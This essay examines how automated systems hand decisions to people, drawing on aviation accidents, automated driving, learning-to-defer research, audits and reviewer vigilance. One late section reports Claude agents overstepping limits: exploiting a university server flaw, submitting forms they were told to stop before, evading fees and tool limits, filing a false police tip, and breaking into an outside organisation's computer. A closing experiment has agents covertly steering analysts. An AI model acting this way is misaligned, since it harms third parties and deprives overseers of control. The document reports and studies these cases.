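At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to its correct approach speed of 137 knots and was still slowing, with the engines at idle. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

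The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of the speed among the causes. It also said that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described the system inadequately. Its acting chairman, quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics, said the crew had relied too much on automated systems "without fully understanding how they interacted".

Confusion of this kind is fairly common in accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed, or about seven out of 26. In more than half, investigators found that the pilots were out of the loop and not prepared to take control. Errors in flying by hand contributed to over 60% and tended to occur in accidents that also involved a difficult change from automatic to manual control. These percentages cover only accidents, so they don't give the chance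 that a particular handover will fail.

When observers on ordinary flights rated a crew's use of automation during climb or descent as poor or marginal, they gave the crew's use of modes as a reason in more than 40% of cases. Some airlines require pilots to call out every change of mode, but others consider this a distraction. Even crews who called out and cross-checked the modes correctly sometimes became confused. The pilots who avoided confusion had usually worked out beforehand what the aircraft would do after each selection.

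### Software that does not yield

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were already flying by hand when Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software moved the controls against them. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed at Ejere, Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

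FAA (2022) lists three features that made the original MCAS dangerous. It acted on a single sensor, so one bad reading could set it off. It reset itself, so a pilot who corrected one downward push of the nose soon had to correct another. It could also move the tail far enough to overpower the crew. The A330's computers would have compared several sensors and stopped when they disagreed.

The Lion Air pilots had even less information, because they did not know that the system existed. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT), traces the accident to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for an "undisclosed" system. The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, after mechanics installed that sensor. That flight's crew made an incomplete entry in the defect log, and nobody fixed the fault.

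Boeing's safety case depended on pilots responding to a change within three seconds, as FAA guidance assumed, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to the Indonesian report as summarized in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines this assumption and how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews in both accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

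Three seconds might be a reasonable response time to expect from a pilot who is watching for one known fault and has one alarm to deal with, but the Lion Air crew had several alarms and a fault that nobody had described to them.

### Surprise

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but this practice may not prepare them as well for emergencies they do not expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three events from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure at take-off. Each pilot faced each event both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the familiar form, but when the same event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between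 pilots.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had twenty airline pilots recover a simulated aircraft from a stall they expected and from one they did not. The pilots had more trouble following the steps they had been taught when the stall surprised them.

Both groups are small, and a pilot in a simulator always knows that something may happen, so the studies probably understate the effect of surprise in the air. They also separate two abilities that training tends to mix. The pilots could recover from a stall when they knew they were in one, but surprise made them worse at recognizing the situation and choosing what to do. The Air France crew had the same two problems.

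### Takeover times in cars

Researchers have measured handovers far more often in cars than in aircraft. Some cars drive themselves in limited conditions and let the driver look away from the road, as long as the driver takes over when the car signals. Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system in Germany in 2022, at first only for slow, dense traffic on motorways.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. The average time from the signal to the driver's first response was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent or when they had already done a takeover in the experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

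An average like this can mislead a designer because half the drivers may need longer, and the system has to work for them too. People testing a self-driving car in a laboratory are also more prepared for a signal than someone in their third week of uneventful commuting.

The larger problem is that takeover time usually measures how soon a person first moves their hands or feet. The Air France pilot would have scored very well, because he took the controls and announced it within seconds, but he did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

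### Better handovers

Designers can try to give the person more time to take over, let the machine keep part of the job, or show how close the machine is to its limit. Researchers have tested giving more time and showing the limit with drivers, and the evidence from aircraft comes mostly from accidents.

An earlier warning helps when the trouble builds up slowly. On China Airlines 006 the autopilot had already turned the wheel about 20 degrees by 10:13:05. An alert at that point, with the wings still nearly level, would have reached the captain 105 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. In the driving simulator study *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers had either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. With five seconds they decided sooner but generally drove worse.

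An earlier warning would have helped the pilots of Air France 447 little, because the first disturbance in the speed readings came about one second before the autopilot disconnected.

A partial withdrawal suits a sudden fault better, because the machine keeps doing what it can still do safely while the person catches up. Under UN Regulation 157, the international rules for self-driving cars on motorways, a car that signals the driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. An aircraft can't stop, but an autopilot that loses its speed readings could in principle hold the nose angle and power from a moment earlier. On Flight 447 it would also have had to increase the power, because the automatic throttle had been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected, and the engines stayed at a setting too low for level flight.

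The A330's automation already withdrew only in part, as its pitch control still held the aircraft roughly level, but this did not save the flight. The pilot had to know which functions remained, and the message "protections lost" was inaccurate because one protection, the limit on the force of a manoeuvre, still worked. Partial withdrawal therefore gives the crew more time but also one more state to understand. The accident investigators did not test an alternative, and it is hard to say whether a clearer message would have been enough.

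The third approach is to display how near the machine is to its limit. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, had 59 drivers ride in a simulated self-driving car through snow. Only one group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. Those drivers took over faster when needed, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was sensible given the snow.

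The French investigators similarly proposed a display for pilots showing the wing's angle to the air and the aircraft's remaining margins, which the A330 did not show directly. They thought it would help a crew make sense of a stall warning, but they did not test it. Pilots may also miss such a display. On China Airlines 006, the turned control wheel clearly showed how much margin the autopilot had left, but the captain wasn't looking at it.

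Changes to mode displays have been tried the longest. Since the FAA's 1996 study, manufacturers have redesigned some displays so that pilots read the active mode from the main screen instead of the panel where they select it. Airlines have added training and callouts. The 2013 working group judged these measures only partially successful.

Regulators required changes to the 737 MAX's software. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists new flight control software to prevent false activation of MCAS, and an alert that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree. The new software compares both sensors before MCAS can act and includes safeguards against a failed one, so it no longer acts on a single bad reading while the pilots work out what to do.

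## How a system chooses which cases go to a person

An autopilot disconnects and sounds an alarm in the cockpit when its sensors disagree or the aircraft passes a set limit. Software that sorts separate cases has no equivalent event to trigger a handover. Its designers have to decide in advance, using criteria a computer can apply, which posts, X-rays or court filings it may settle and which it must refer to a person.

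### Weighing an error against a review

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for machines that sort inputs into categories, such as those that read printed characters. He set a fixed penalty for withholding an answer, and the machine should withhold one when the expected penalty for error is higher than that. He returned to the balance between making errors and withholding answers in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

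In a hybrid decision system, withholding an answer means referring the case. Write p for the machine's confidence, L for the cost of a wrong answer and c for the cost of a review. The machine is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should refer the case when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 5, in the same unit. An answer at 97% confidence has an expected loss of 3, less than that of a review, so the machine settles the case. At 90% the expected loss is 10, so the case goes to a person. The break-even point is 95%. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that plugging a program's estimated probabilities into the formula is enough, so a designer doesn't need a special kind of program.

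A higher threshold means fewer errors and more referrals. Chow showed in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from how the referral rate changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 90% to 92% sends another 300 of 10,000 cases to people. The machine had about a 9% chance of being wrong on each of those, so the change removes about 27 machine errors. An organisation can calculate this without checking any answers, provided the confidence figures are accurate.

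One threshold isn't enough when some mistakes are worse than others, as is often the case. Suppose leaving a real threat online counts as a loss of 1,000, removing a harmless joke as a loss of 10, and a review by someone who never errs as a loss of 5. The software should leave a post up only if the chance that it is a threat is below 0.5%, remove it only if that chance is above 50%, and send everything in between to a person. A single 95% confidence threshold would leave up a post with a 4% chance of being a threat, for an expected loss of 40.

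### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's rule gives referral a fixed price, as if the case were safe once it left the machine. But reviewers make mistakes too. If h is the reviewer's error rate on the case in question, referral costs c for the review plus hL for the reviewer's possible error. The machine should now refer when

(1 − p)L > c + hL

With the same costs as before, a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time should receive cases on which the machine is less than 93% confident. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold drops to 85%, so a case on which the machine is 88% confident should stay with the machine.

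Higher stakes raise the confidence threshold, but only up to a limit set by the reviewer's error rate. If an error costs 10,000 and a review still costs 5, the system should send a perfect reviewer every case in which its confidence is below 99.95%. If the reviewer errs 2% of the time, the threshold falls to 97.95%, and it can never pass 98% however large L becomes. By this calculation, high stakes justify paying for a review only if the person is more accurate than the system. Wu wants people to decide death sentences even where software is more accurate, so his view must rest on something that no value of L can represent.

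The error rate h has to describe the kind of case being decided, but an organisation is more likely to know its reviewers' average across all cases. Suppose a reviewer is right on 97% of easy cases, which make up nine tenths of the total, and on 77% of hard ones. The average is 95%, which gives a threshold of 90%. If the machine is 85% confident on a hard case, it therefore refers the case to the reviewer. The reviewer has a 23% chance of error on such a case, so referral costs 28, compared with 15 for accepting the machine's answer. The right threshold for hard cases is 72%. The average is misleading because it comes mostly from easy cases, which the reviewer will stop receiving.

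A machine's low confidence alone is therefore a poor guide to which cases should go to a person. A radiologist may be no more able than the software to read a blurred X-ray, and in thick fog the crew leaves the landing to the autopilot because people are worse at it. Referral helps most with cases like the annoyed wife's threat, which was hard for the software of 2019 but would be easy for almost any human reader.

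### Learning to defer

The value of h for a new case is unknown, but software can estimate it from past decisions. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed a method called learning to defer, which trains a machine on both its own errors and those of the person behind it. Their example is a program that checks for melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should answer despite its doubts. It should also refer illnesses that the doctor knows well more often than its own uncertainty would suggest. They proved that Chow's approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

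They applied the same reasoning to bias. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased program should refer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. In their experiments, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the person was biased or inconsistent. They simulated the people, though, because records of real decisions were hard to get.

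Much later work builds on the training method in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). In their method, a case adds one to the loss only if the machine decides it wrongly, or if the machine refers it and the person gets it wrong. The average loss is lowest when the machine refers every case that the person is at least as likely to get right as the machine is. This is the formula above with the cost of a review set to zero, and a designer can add that cost back in.

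A computer can't easily minimise a count of errors, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth function that has the same best solution. They treat "refer" as one more answer, so a program that sorts pictures into ten categories gets an eleventh output. Each training example includes the picture, the correct category and the category the person chose. Training always raises the score of the correct category, and it raises the score of "refer" only when the person was right.

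After ideal training, each score is a probability of being right divided by one plus the person's chance of being right, so that all the scores add up to one. Suppose the best category has an 80% chance of being correct and the person has a 90% chance of being right. Dividing both figures by 1.9 gives the category a score of 42% and "refer" a score of 47%, so the case goes to the person.

One could instead train the machine by itself, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this works if the machine can learn any pattern, but object to it for simpler machines. In their example, there are two groups of cases, the person is perfect on the larger group, and the machine can only separate answers with a straight line. If the machine is trained alone, it must use one line for both groups, and that line suits neither. If it is trained together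 with the referral rule, it fits the smaller group and refers the larger one to the person. The machine is then useless on the larger group, so it cannot stand in when the person is away.

### What the records leave out

The method needs three things for every past case: the input, the person's decision and the correct answer. Hospitals can sometimes get the correct answer from a later biopsy, but courts usually have only the ruling. If a designer used past rulings as both the person's decision and the correct answer, the judge's calculated error rate would always be zero. If there were also no penalty for referring cases, the system would learn to refer every case to the judge.

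Collecting enough decisions from one reviewer is also slow. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes, but a pooled record won't show that one doctor is unusually good at something. Once the system is running, it gathers evidence about reviewers only from the cases it refers to them. Reviewers also tire, so Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the referral rule should follow reviewers' recent results instead of assuming their performance stays the same.

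Good reviewers often have information the machine lacks, which makes it harder to choose which cases to send them. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may recognise a symptom as normal for that patient. The referral rule has only the machine's inputs, so it can estimate only how often the doctor is right about patients who look similar in the data. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that a system which delegates decisions must identify quite precisely the cases in which each member of the team is better. The more expert the person, the more precise the system must be, and it can't be precise enough when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. They also point out that a referral system with a complete picture of both members could make the decisions itself.

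A system can sometimes do better by asking a person for missing information than by handing over the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers, each matching one combination of two yes-or-no facts. The machine has one fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the doctor has the other, from talking to the patient. Either of them alone can only narrow the answer to two possibilities and guess, so the system is right half the time no matter how it chooses between them. If the doctor types in the second fact, the machine is right every time.

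The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that everything above assumes one party decides each case alone. When reviewers can take only a fixed share of cases, Pugnana and colleagues recommend that the system rank cases by how much a person is expected to help and send reviewers those at the top. If the machine is 60% likely to be right on one case and the person 62%, while on another the figures are 80% and 98%, the reviewer should take the second case, even though the machine is more confident about it.

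### Tests with real reviewers

Until recently, most experiments on learning to defer in medical imaging used simulated doctors. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without help from an AI system. The task was to say whether each of 14 conditions was present. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with the AI's help 92.3%.

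Standard learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues then added the option of referring a case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system referred 38.2% of cases. It made about two thirds fewer errors than radiologists who always had the AI's help.

The result is encouraging but has limits. Because different radiologists had read different images, Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one composite reader, which does not correspond to any real radiologist. They also used stored images, and a clinical trial would be a harder test. A version of their system that received only the name of the condition, without the image or the AI's answer, did just as well, at 97.5%, so it must have been choosing by type of question rather than picking out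 the difficult X-rays. Standard learning to defer gained nothing from the same information, which is puzzling. Sun and colleagues suspect that it fitted itself too closely to a small set of data. On two larger sets of X-rays, standard learning to defer beat both the AI and the radiologists by one to four percentage points, but the AI's answers in those tests were simulated.

Referral can also change how well the reviewer performs. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common referral methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred about a tenth of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. A hospital might want this, since a doctor should see these patients. In other tests, where the researchers deliberately made one type of case scarce in training, that type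 could make up about 90% of the referred cases.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how the mix of cases affects people's judgment by asking 226 volunteers to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When the mix was even, the volunteers correctly identified about 72% of the smooth galaxies. When nine in ten pictures were smooth, they identified only 62% of them. Likewise, they were less accurate on galaxies that were not smooth when those made up most of the pictures. The researchers think that after a long run of identical answers people start to doubt themselves and switch, as students do in a multiple-choice test when the answer has been B five times in a row.

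The volunteers were not experts, and nobody had told them that the mix of cases might be uneven or whether their answers were right. Trained radiologists may be more consistent. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that h is a fixed property of the reviewer, unaffected when the designer adjusts the threshold. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that warning reviewers about the mix might help, but they did not test this.

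### Confident errors

Every rule so far depends on the machine's confidence being accurate. Suppose a system with a 93% threshold gives 2,000 answers at 97% confidence. Its operators expect 60 errors. If only 80% of the answers are correct, the system makes 400 errors and refers none of them to a person. At 100 per error, they cost 40,000 instead of 6,000. Sending all 2,000 cases to a reviewer who errs 2% of the time would have cost 14,000.

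Raising the threshold a little doesn't help, because these cases look safer than many that the machine already refers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and referrals when the probability estimates are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each category, which works better if the errors in the estimates differ between categories.

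The most direct defence is calibration, which means making stated confidence match actual accuracy. The operators take cases with known answers and measure the machine's accuracy on those it marked 97%. If it got 80% of them right, they relabel such answers as 80%, and these cases now fall below the threshold and go to a person.

The check can still pass while a large group of cases goes wrong. For example, a machine might mark 15,600 posts as 97% certain. Of these, 13,600 are in ordinary English, and the machine is right about 99.5% of them, which leaves 68 errors. The other 2,000 are in a dialect that was rare in its training data, and it gets 400 of them wrong. The total is 468 errors, exactly 3% of the posts, so the machine is perfectly calibrated overall. Nalisnick and colleagues describe calibration as always relative to some way of grouping the cases, and the coarsest grouping gives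 the weakest guarantee. To find this problem, someone would have to think of checking the dialect separately.

A second program can measure how much each new case differs from the training data and refer it to a person if the difference is too large, however confident the machine is. This would probably catch a post in a language that was rare in the training data. It is less likely to catch a post that uses a common word in a new slang sense, because that post would look like thousands of others.

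Random audits can find errors without anyone having to guess where they are. The system sends a reviewer a random sample of the cases it would otherwise have settled, and the operators compare the two answers. If they audit 5% of the 15,600 posts, they check 780 and find about 23 errors, again a rate of about 3%, which looks fine. But about 20 of those errors will be among the 100 or so dialect posts in the sample, and a person reading the errors has a fair chance of noticing what they have in common. Madras and colleagues cite work by Attenberg and colleagues on how poorly models learn where their own predictions are unreliable, particularly in rare cases, and on how people can audit for this.

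Audits provide evidence that a system's ordinary operation doesn't. In testimony to the US Senate, quoted by Wu, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content the company took down, its AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. That figure leaves out content that the software missed and nobody reported. Checking a random sample of the posts left online would show roughly how much there was. Audits also record how reviewers handle cases that the system doesn't normally refer, which provides some of the missing data needed for learning to defer.

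Auditing a sample of cases is a weak safeguard against rare disasters. If the machine is wrong on one case in a hundred, an audit of 300 cases will find no errors about 5% of the time. If it is wrong on one in ten thousand, an auditor would need tens of thousands of cases to be as likely to find an error. Audits also find only the errors that a reviewer can recognise.

### A machine that did not stop

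Many AI systems now carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and they refer a decision to a person by stopping to ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's language model, did not stop. Anthropic sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites (some belonging to US government agencies), getting past a token or fee that guarded some data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool.

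Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one version of Claude hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Another version had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given.

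A referral rule based on confidence would have missed most of this. The server flaw let Claude complete the calculation, so a high estimate of success would have been correct. The case had become hard because nobody had authorised the only way left to proceed. Software that acts as well as answers therefore needs a separate rule that refers the case to a person whenever the permitted route fails.

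Writing down what counts as permitted is difficult too. In July 2026, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, a version of Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. A list of allowed actions, with everything else referred to a person, would have covered the gap but caused many more interruptions. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than two months later, a delay one would expect when a machine settles a case without a person looking.

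Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Its report collects incidents but doesn't count the times Claude did stop, so it can't show how common the failure is. A machine also needs a working way to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in an earlier test a version of Claude tried eight times to leave an impossible task, could not, and went on to break into an outside organisation's computer.

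### Who may choose

Under all these rules, software chooses which cases go to a person, and people set the costs and thresholds. Wu treated "who decides when a human should decide?" as a question in its own right. Letting the machine choose takes the least extra work, since it has already examined every case, but it can't detect its own confident errors and so doesn't pass those cases to a person.

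A rule based on stakes avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the machine's confidence. Legislators or managers name a type of case, such as a prison sentence or the closing of an account, and every case of that type goes to a person. The ban on using the autopilot just after take-off is a rule of this kind, since it applies however well the autopilot is working. Such a rule is easy to check and hard for a faulty machine to bypass. However, it sends people many easy cases, and it fails if the machine decides each case's type.

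People affected by a decision can also send it to a person themselves, by complaining. When Facebook removes a post, it notifies the poster, who may appeal to a human reviewer. Some laws guarantee such a review. Complaints can expose errors that the machine made with high confidence, because the complainant has information the machine lacks and a reason to provide it. But people complain only about errors that hurt them and that they notice. A man whose threat the software mistook for a joke won't appeal, and his target may never have seen the post. Someone turned down for a job may not find out that software made the decision. Confident and well-informed people are also likely to appeal more often, so the cases people appeal may not be the worst ones.

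Wu himself suggested a human gatekeeper, modelled on how the US Supreme Court chooses appeals. The court receives several thousand petitions a year, hears fewer than a hundred, and takes a case when four of the nine justices vote to hear it. A person who picks cases can respond to something that no designer foresaw, and can recognise a case like that of the murdering heir even when the software assigns high confidence to its reading of the rules.

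Gatekeeping takes a lot of time, however, if people have to look at every case. Ten seconds on each of a million posts comes to about 2,800 hours. The Supreme Court can manage because someone who lost in a lower court has already petitioned and explained in writing why the case matters. A platform that copied the court would still need either complaints, which miss some cases, or software to draw up a shortlist. On a platform the size of Facebook, people and software almost have to share the choosing.

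Facebook's plans for a review board, as Wu described them in 2019, followed the court fairly closely. About forty outside members would decide the hardest questions in panels of three and publish written decisions within two weeks. They could overrule the company on a post and suggest policy changes, but could not rewrite its rules.

A gatekeeper can also choose a case because the ruling will settle others. Chow's formula leaves this reason out, since it weighs each case separately. The Supreme Court often takes an appeal because lower courts disagree and its answer will bind them all. Platforms have a similar reason to refer a joke like "Kill all the men" to a person. The joke may matter little, but a considered ruling on it can settle thousands of others, and Wu reports that Facebook and Twitter had policy groups that changed their guidelines in response to hard cases. The value of referring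 such a case depends on how many more like it will follow, which the machine's confidence about a single post does not measure.

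## Watching a machine that rarely fails

A good rule for referring cases to a person is of little use if that person has stopped paying attention. Some jobs make this more likely than others. A reviewer has to answer each case that arrives, while a monitor has to notice without any prompt that something has gone wrong.

Pilots in cruise are monitors, as are control room operators in automatic plants and drivers who must watch the road while their cars steer themselves. Radiologists who read the X-rays that software refers to them are reviewers, as are content moderators. Doing nothing is nearly always correct for a monitor, so a colleague can't easily tell whether a monitor is paying attention.

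Some people who are called reviewers actually work as monitors. An AI agent that writes software or runs commands on a computer may ask its user's permission before each action. Like many reviewers, the user can take as long as she likes to decide. But almost all the actions are harmless, so her task is to spot a rare bad command in a long run of good ones. Airport baggage screeners are in much the same position.

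### How attention drifts

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find how long a radar operator in an aircraft could usefully keep watch. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a dial in small regular jumps and had to report the occasional double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Bainbridge's claim that attention fails within half an hour is based on work of this kind.

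Mackworth's volunteers had nothing else to do, but most people who monitor machines have several jobs at once. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied.

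When the same researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught the failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the system was. Complacency in this experiment looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness. A busy person stops checking whatever behaves predictably and attends to something else, which is reasonable until the predictable thing fails.

Experienced airline pilots show a similar pattern. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, put sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each acted as the pilot monitoring and had to call out nine altitudes during the descent. They missed 25% of the callouts, and only one pilot made all nine.

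The pilots' performance did not decline during the flights, which lasted about 16 minutes each. They never watched the instruments long enough for that to happen, because they also had to talk on the radio and operate equipment. But these other duties caused them to miss callouts. Pilots who were only monitoring when a callout was due made it 82% of the time, compared with 42% for those busy with something else.

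When the pilots were not busy, their minds wandered. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. At the highest level of automation, both pilots mostly watch the same system, yet the volunteers reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 41% of the time as pilot monitoring and 21% of the time as pilot flying. Simply having the monitor's role seems to have made them feel less involved.

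The pilots had some control over their stray thoughts. On approaches, where they often had to wait for the controller's next instruction, 32 of their 38 stray thoughts came during the waits and did little harm. Arrivals had few such gaps because one altitude followed right after another. A missed callout also doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, since the aircraft may level off correctly anyway. The other pilot in the simulator had orders not to volunteer help, whereas a real colleague would.

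Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in flight* (2014) partly supports Wu's hope that automation frees people to think. Eighteen pilots flew an arrival into New York in a simulator, using as much automation as they liked. At the higher level of automation, 56% of their reported thoughts were about the flight as a whole, such as planning ahead, compared with 29% at the lower level. But 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to flying when the flight was going to plan, compared with 7% when it was not. Pilots paid more attention once the flight stopped going to plan, which doesn't help with a problem they haven't noticed.

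The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group judged that pilots had been overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of the 26 accidents it reviewed.

### Rare targets

Even people who look carefully at every case miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

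The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but later experiments by Wolfe's group indicated that people who expect to find nothing need stronger evidence before they report something. This seems to contradict the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, in which volunteers got worse at recognising the common type. The results may differ because nobody told those volunteers whether their answers were right, so they could not learn how much more common one type was. By contrast, a screener who opens suspicious bags soon learns that most are harmless.

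So in a hybrid decision system, the person checking the machine catches a smaller share of its errors as the machine improves. Suppose a person checks all 10,000 of a machine's decisions, and Wolfe's figures apply. If the machine is wrong on 10% of cases, it makes 1,000 errors and the person misses 160 of them. If it is wrong on 1%, it makes 100 errors and the person misses 30. The better machine still leaves far fewer mistakes, but a manager who assumed that the checker would keep catching 84% of errors would expect only 16 to get through, just over half the actual number.

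### An alarm that is usually false

If people are poor at watching, the obvious answer is to have a machine watch and sound an alarm when a person is needed. The person then goes back to reviewing instead of monitoring. This works well if the alarm is usually right, which is hard to achieve when failures are rare.

Suppose one case in 10,000 involves a real failure, and an alarm catches every failure but also goes off in 1% of the cases where nothing is wrong. In 10,000 cases, it will sound once for the real failure and give about 100 false alarms. About 99% of its alarms are therefore false, even though it stays silent in 99% of the cases without a failure.

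An alarm that is right only about once in 100 times may still be worth answering. By the rule for referrals, a person should respond whenever missing a failure would be worse than making about 100 checks. If each check takes five minutes, finding one failure takes a little over eight hours, which is worthwhile if the failure would destroy an aircraft but not if it would misfile a form. People don't make this calculation every time. After the fortieth false alarm, they tend to ignore the alarm or switch it off, and designers often make this more likely by setting its sensitivity without considering how rare the failure is. Before the Air France 447 accident, most crews who heard a stall warning in similar circumstances also thought it was irrelevant.

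To make even half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%. A less sensitive alarm would do this but would miss some failures. Another way is to sound the alarm only when two detectors both detect a failure. If each gives a false alarm in 1% of cases where nothing has failed, and their errors are independent, both will do so in 0.01%. But if each detector also misses 5% of real failures, the pair will miss almost 10%. Detectors that share a design or data source may also make the same mistake at the same time, in which case the second adds little.

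### Reviewers who have seen the machine's answer

A reviewer who receives a case along with the machine's answer may accept that answer without checking it against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggested grades were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment included more wrong suggestions than a hospital would probably tolerate, which should have made the radiologists suspicious.

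Suppose a machine refers its doubtful cases, on which it is right 70% of the time, to a radiologist and shows them its answer. Based on the figures above, an experienced radiologist would be right on about 71% of these cases, hardly better than the machine alone. An inexperienced one would be right on 62%, so their review would make the results worse.

A more recent experiment at Anthropic tested people working with an AI agent on a long analysis. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts, all experienced in working out causes from data, used Claude to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told each agent to argue for one option, picked at random, without distorting the data.

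The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% of them used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not wrong to agree. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, following a good argument is not the same as giving up one's judgement. The effect on the conclusion was also weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative, and the statistical evidence for this effect was borderline. Still, an organisation that counts on the analyst as an independent check on the agent is overestimating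 the analyst's independence.

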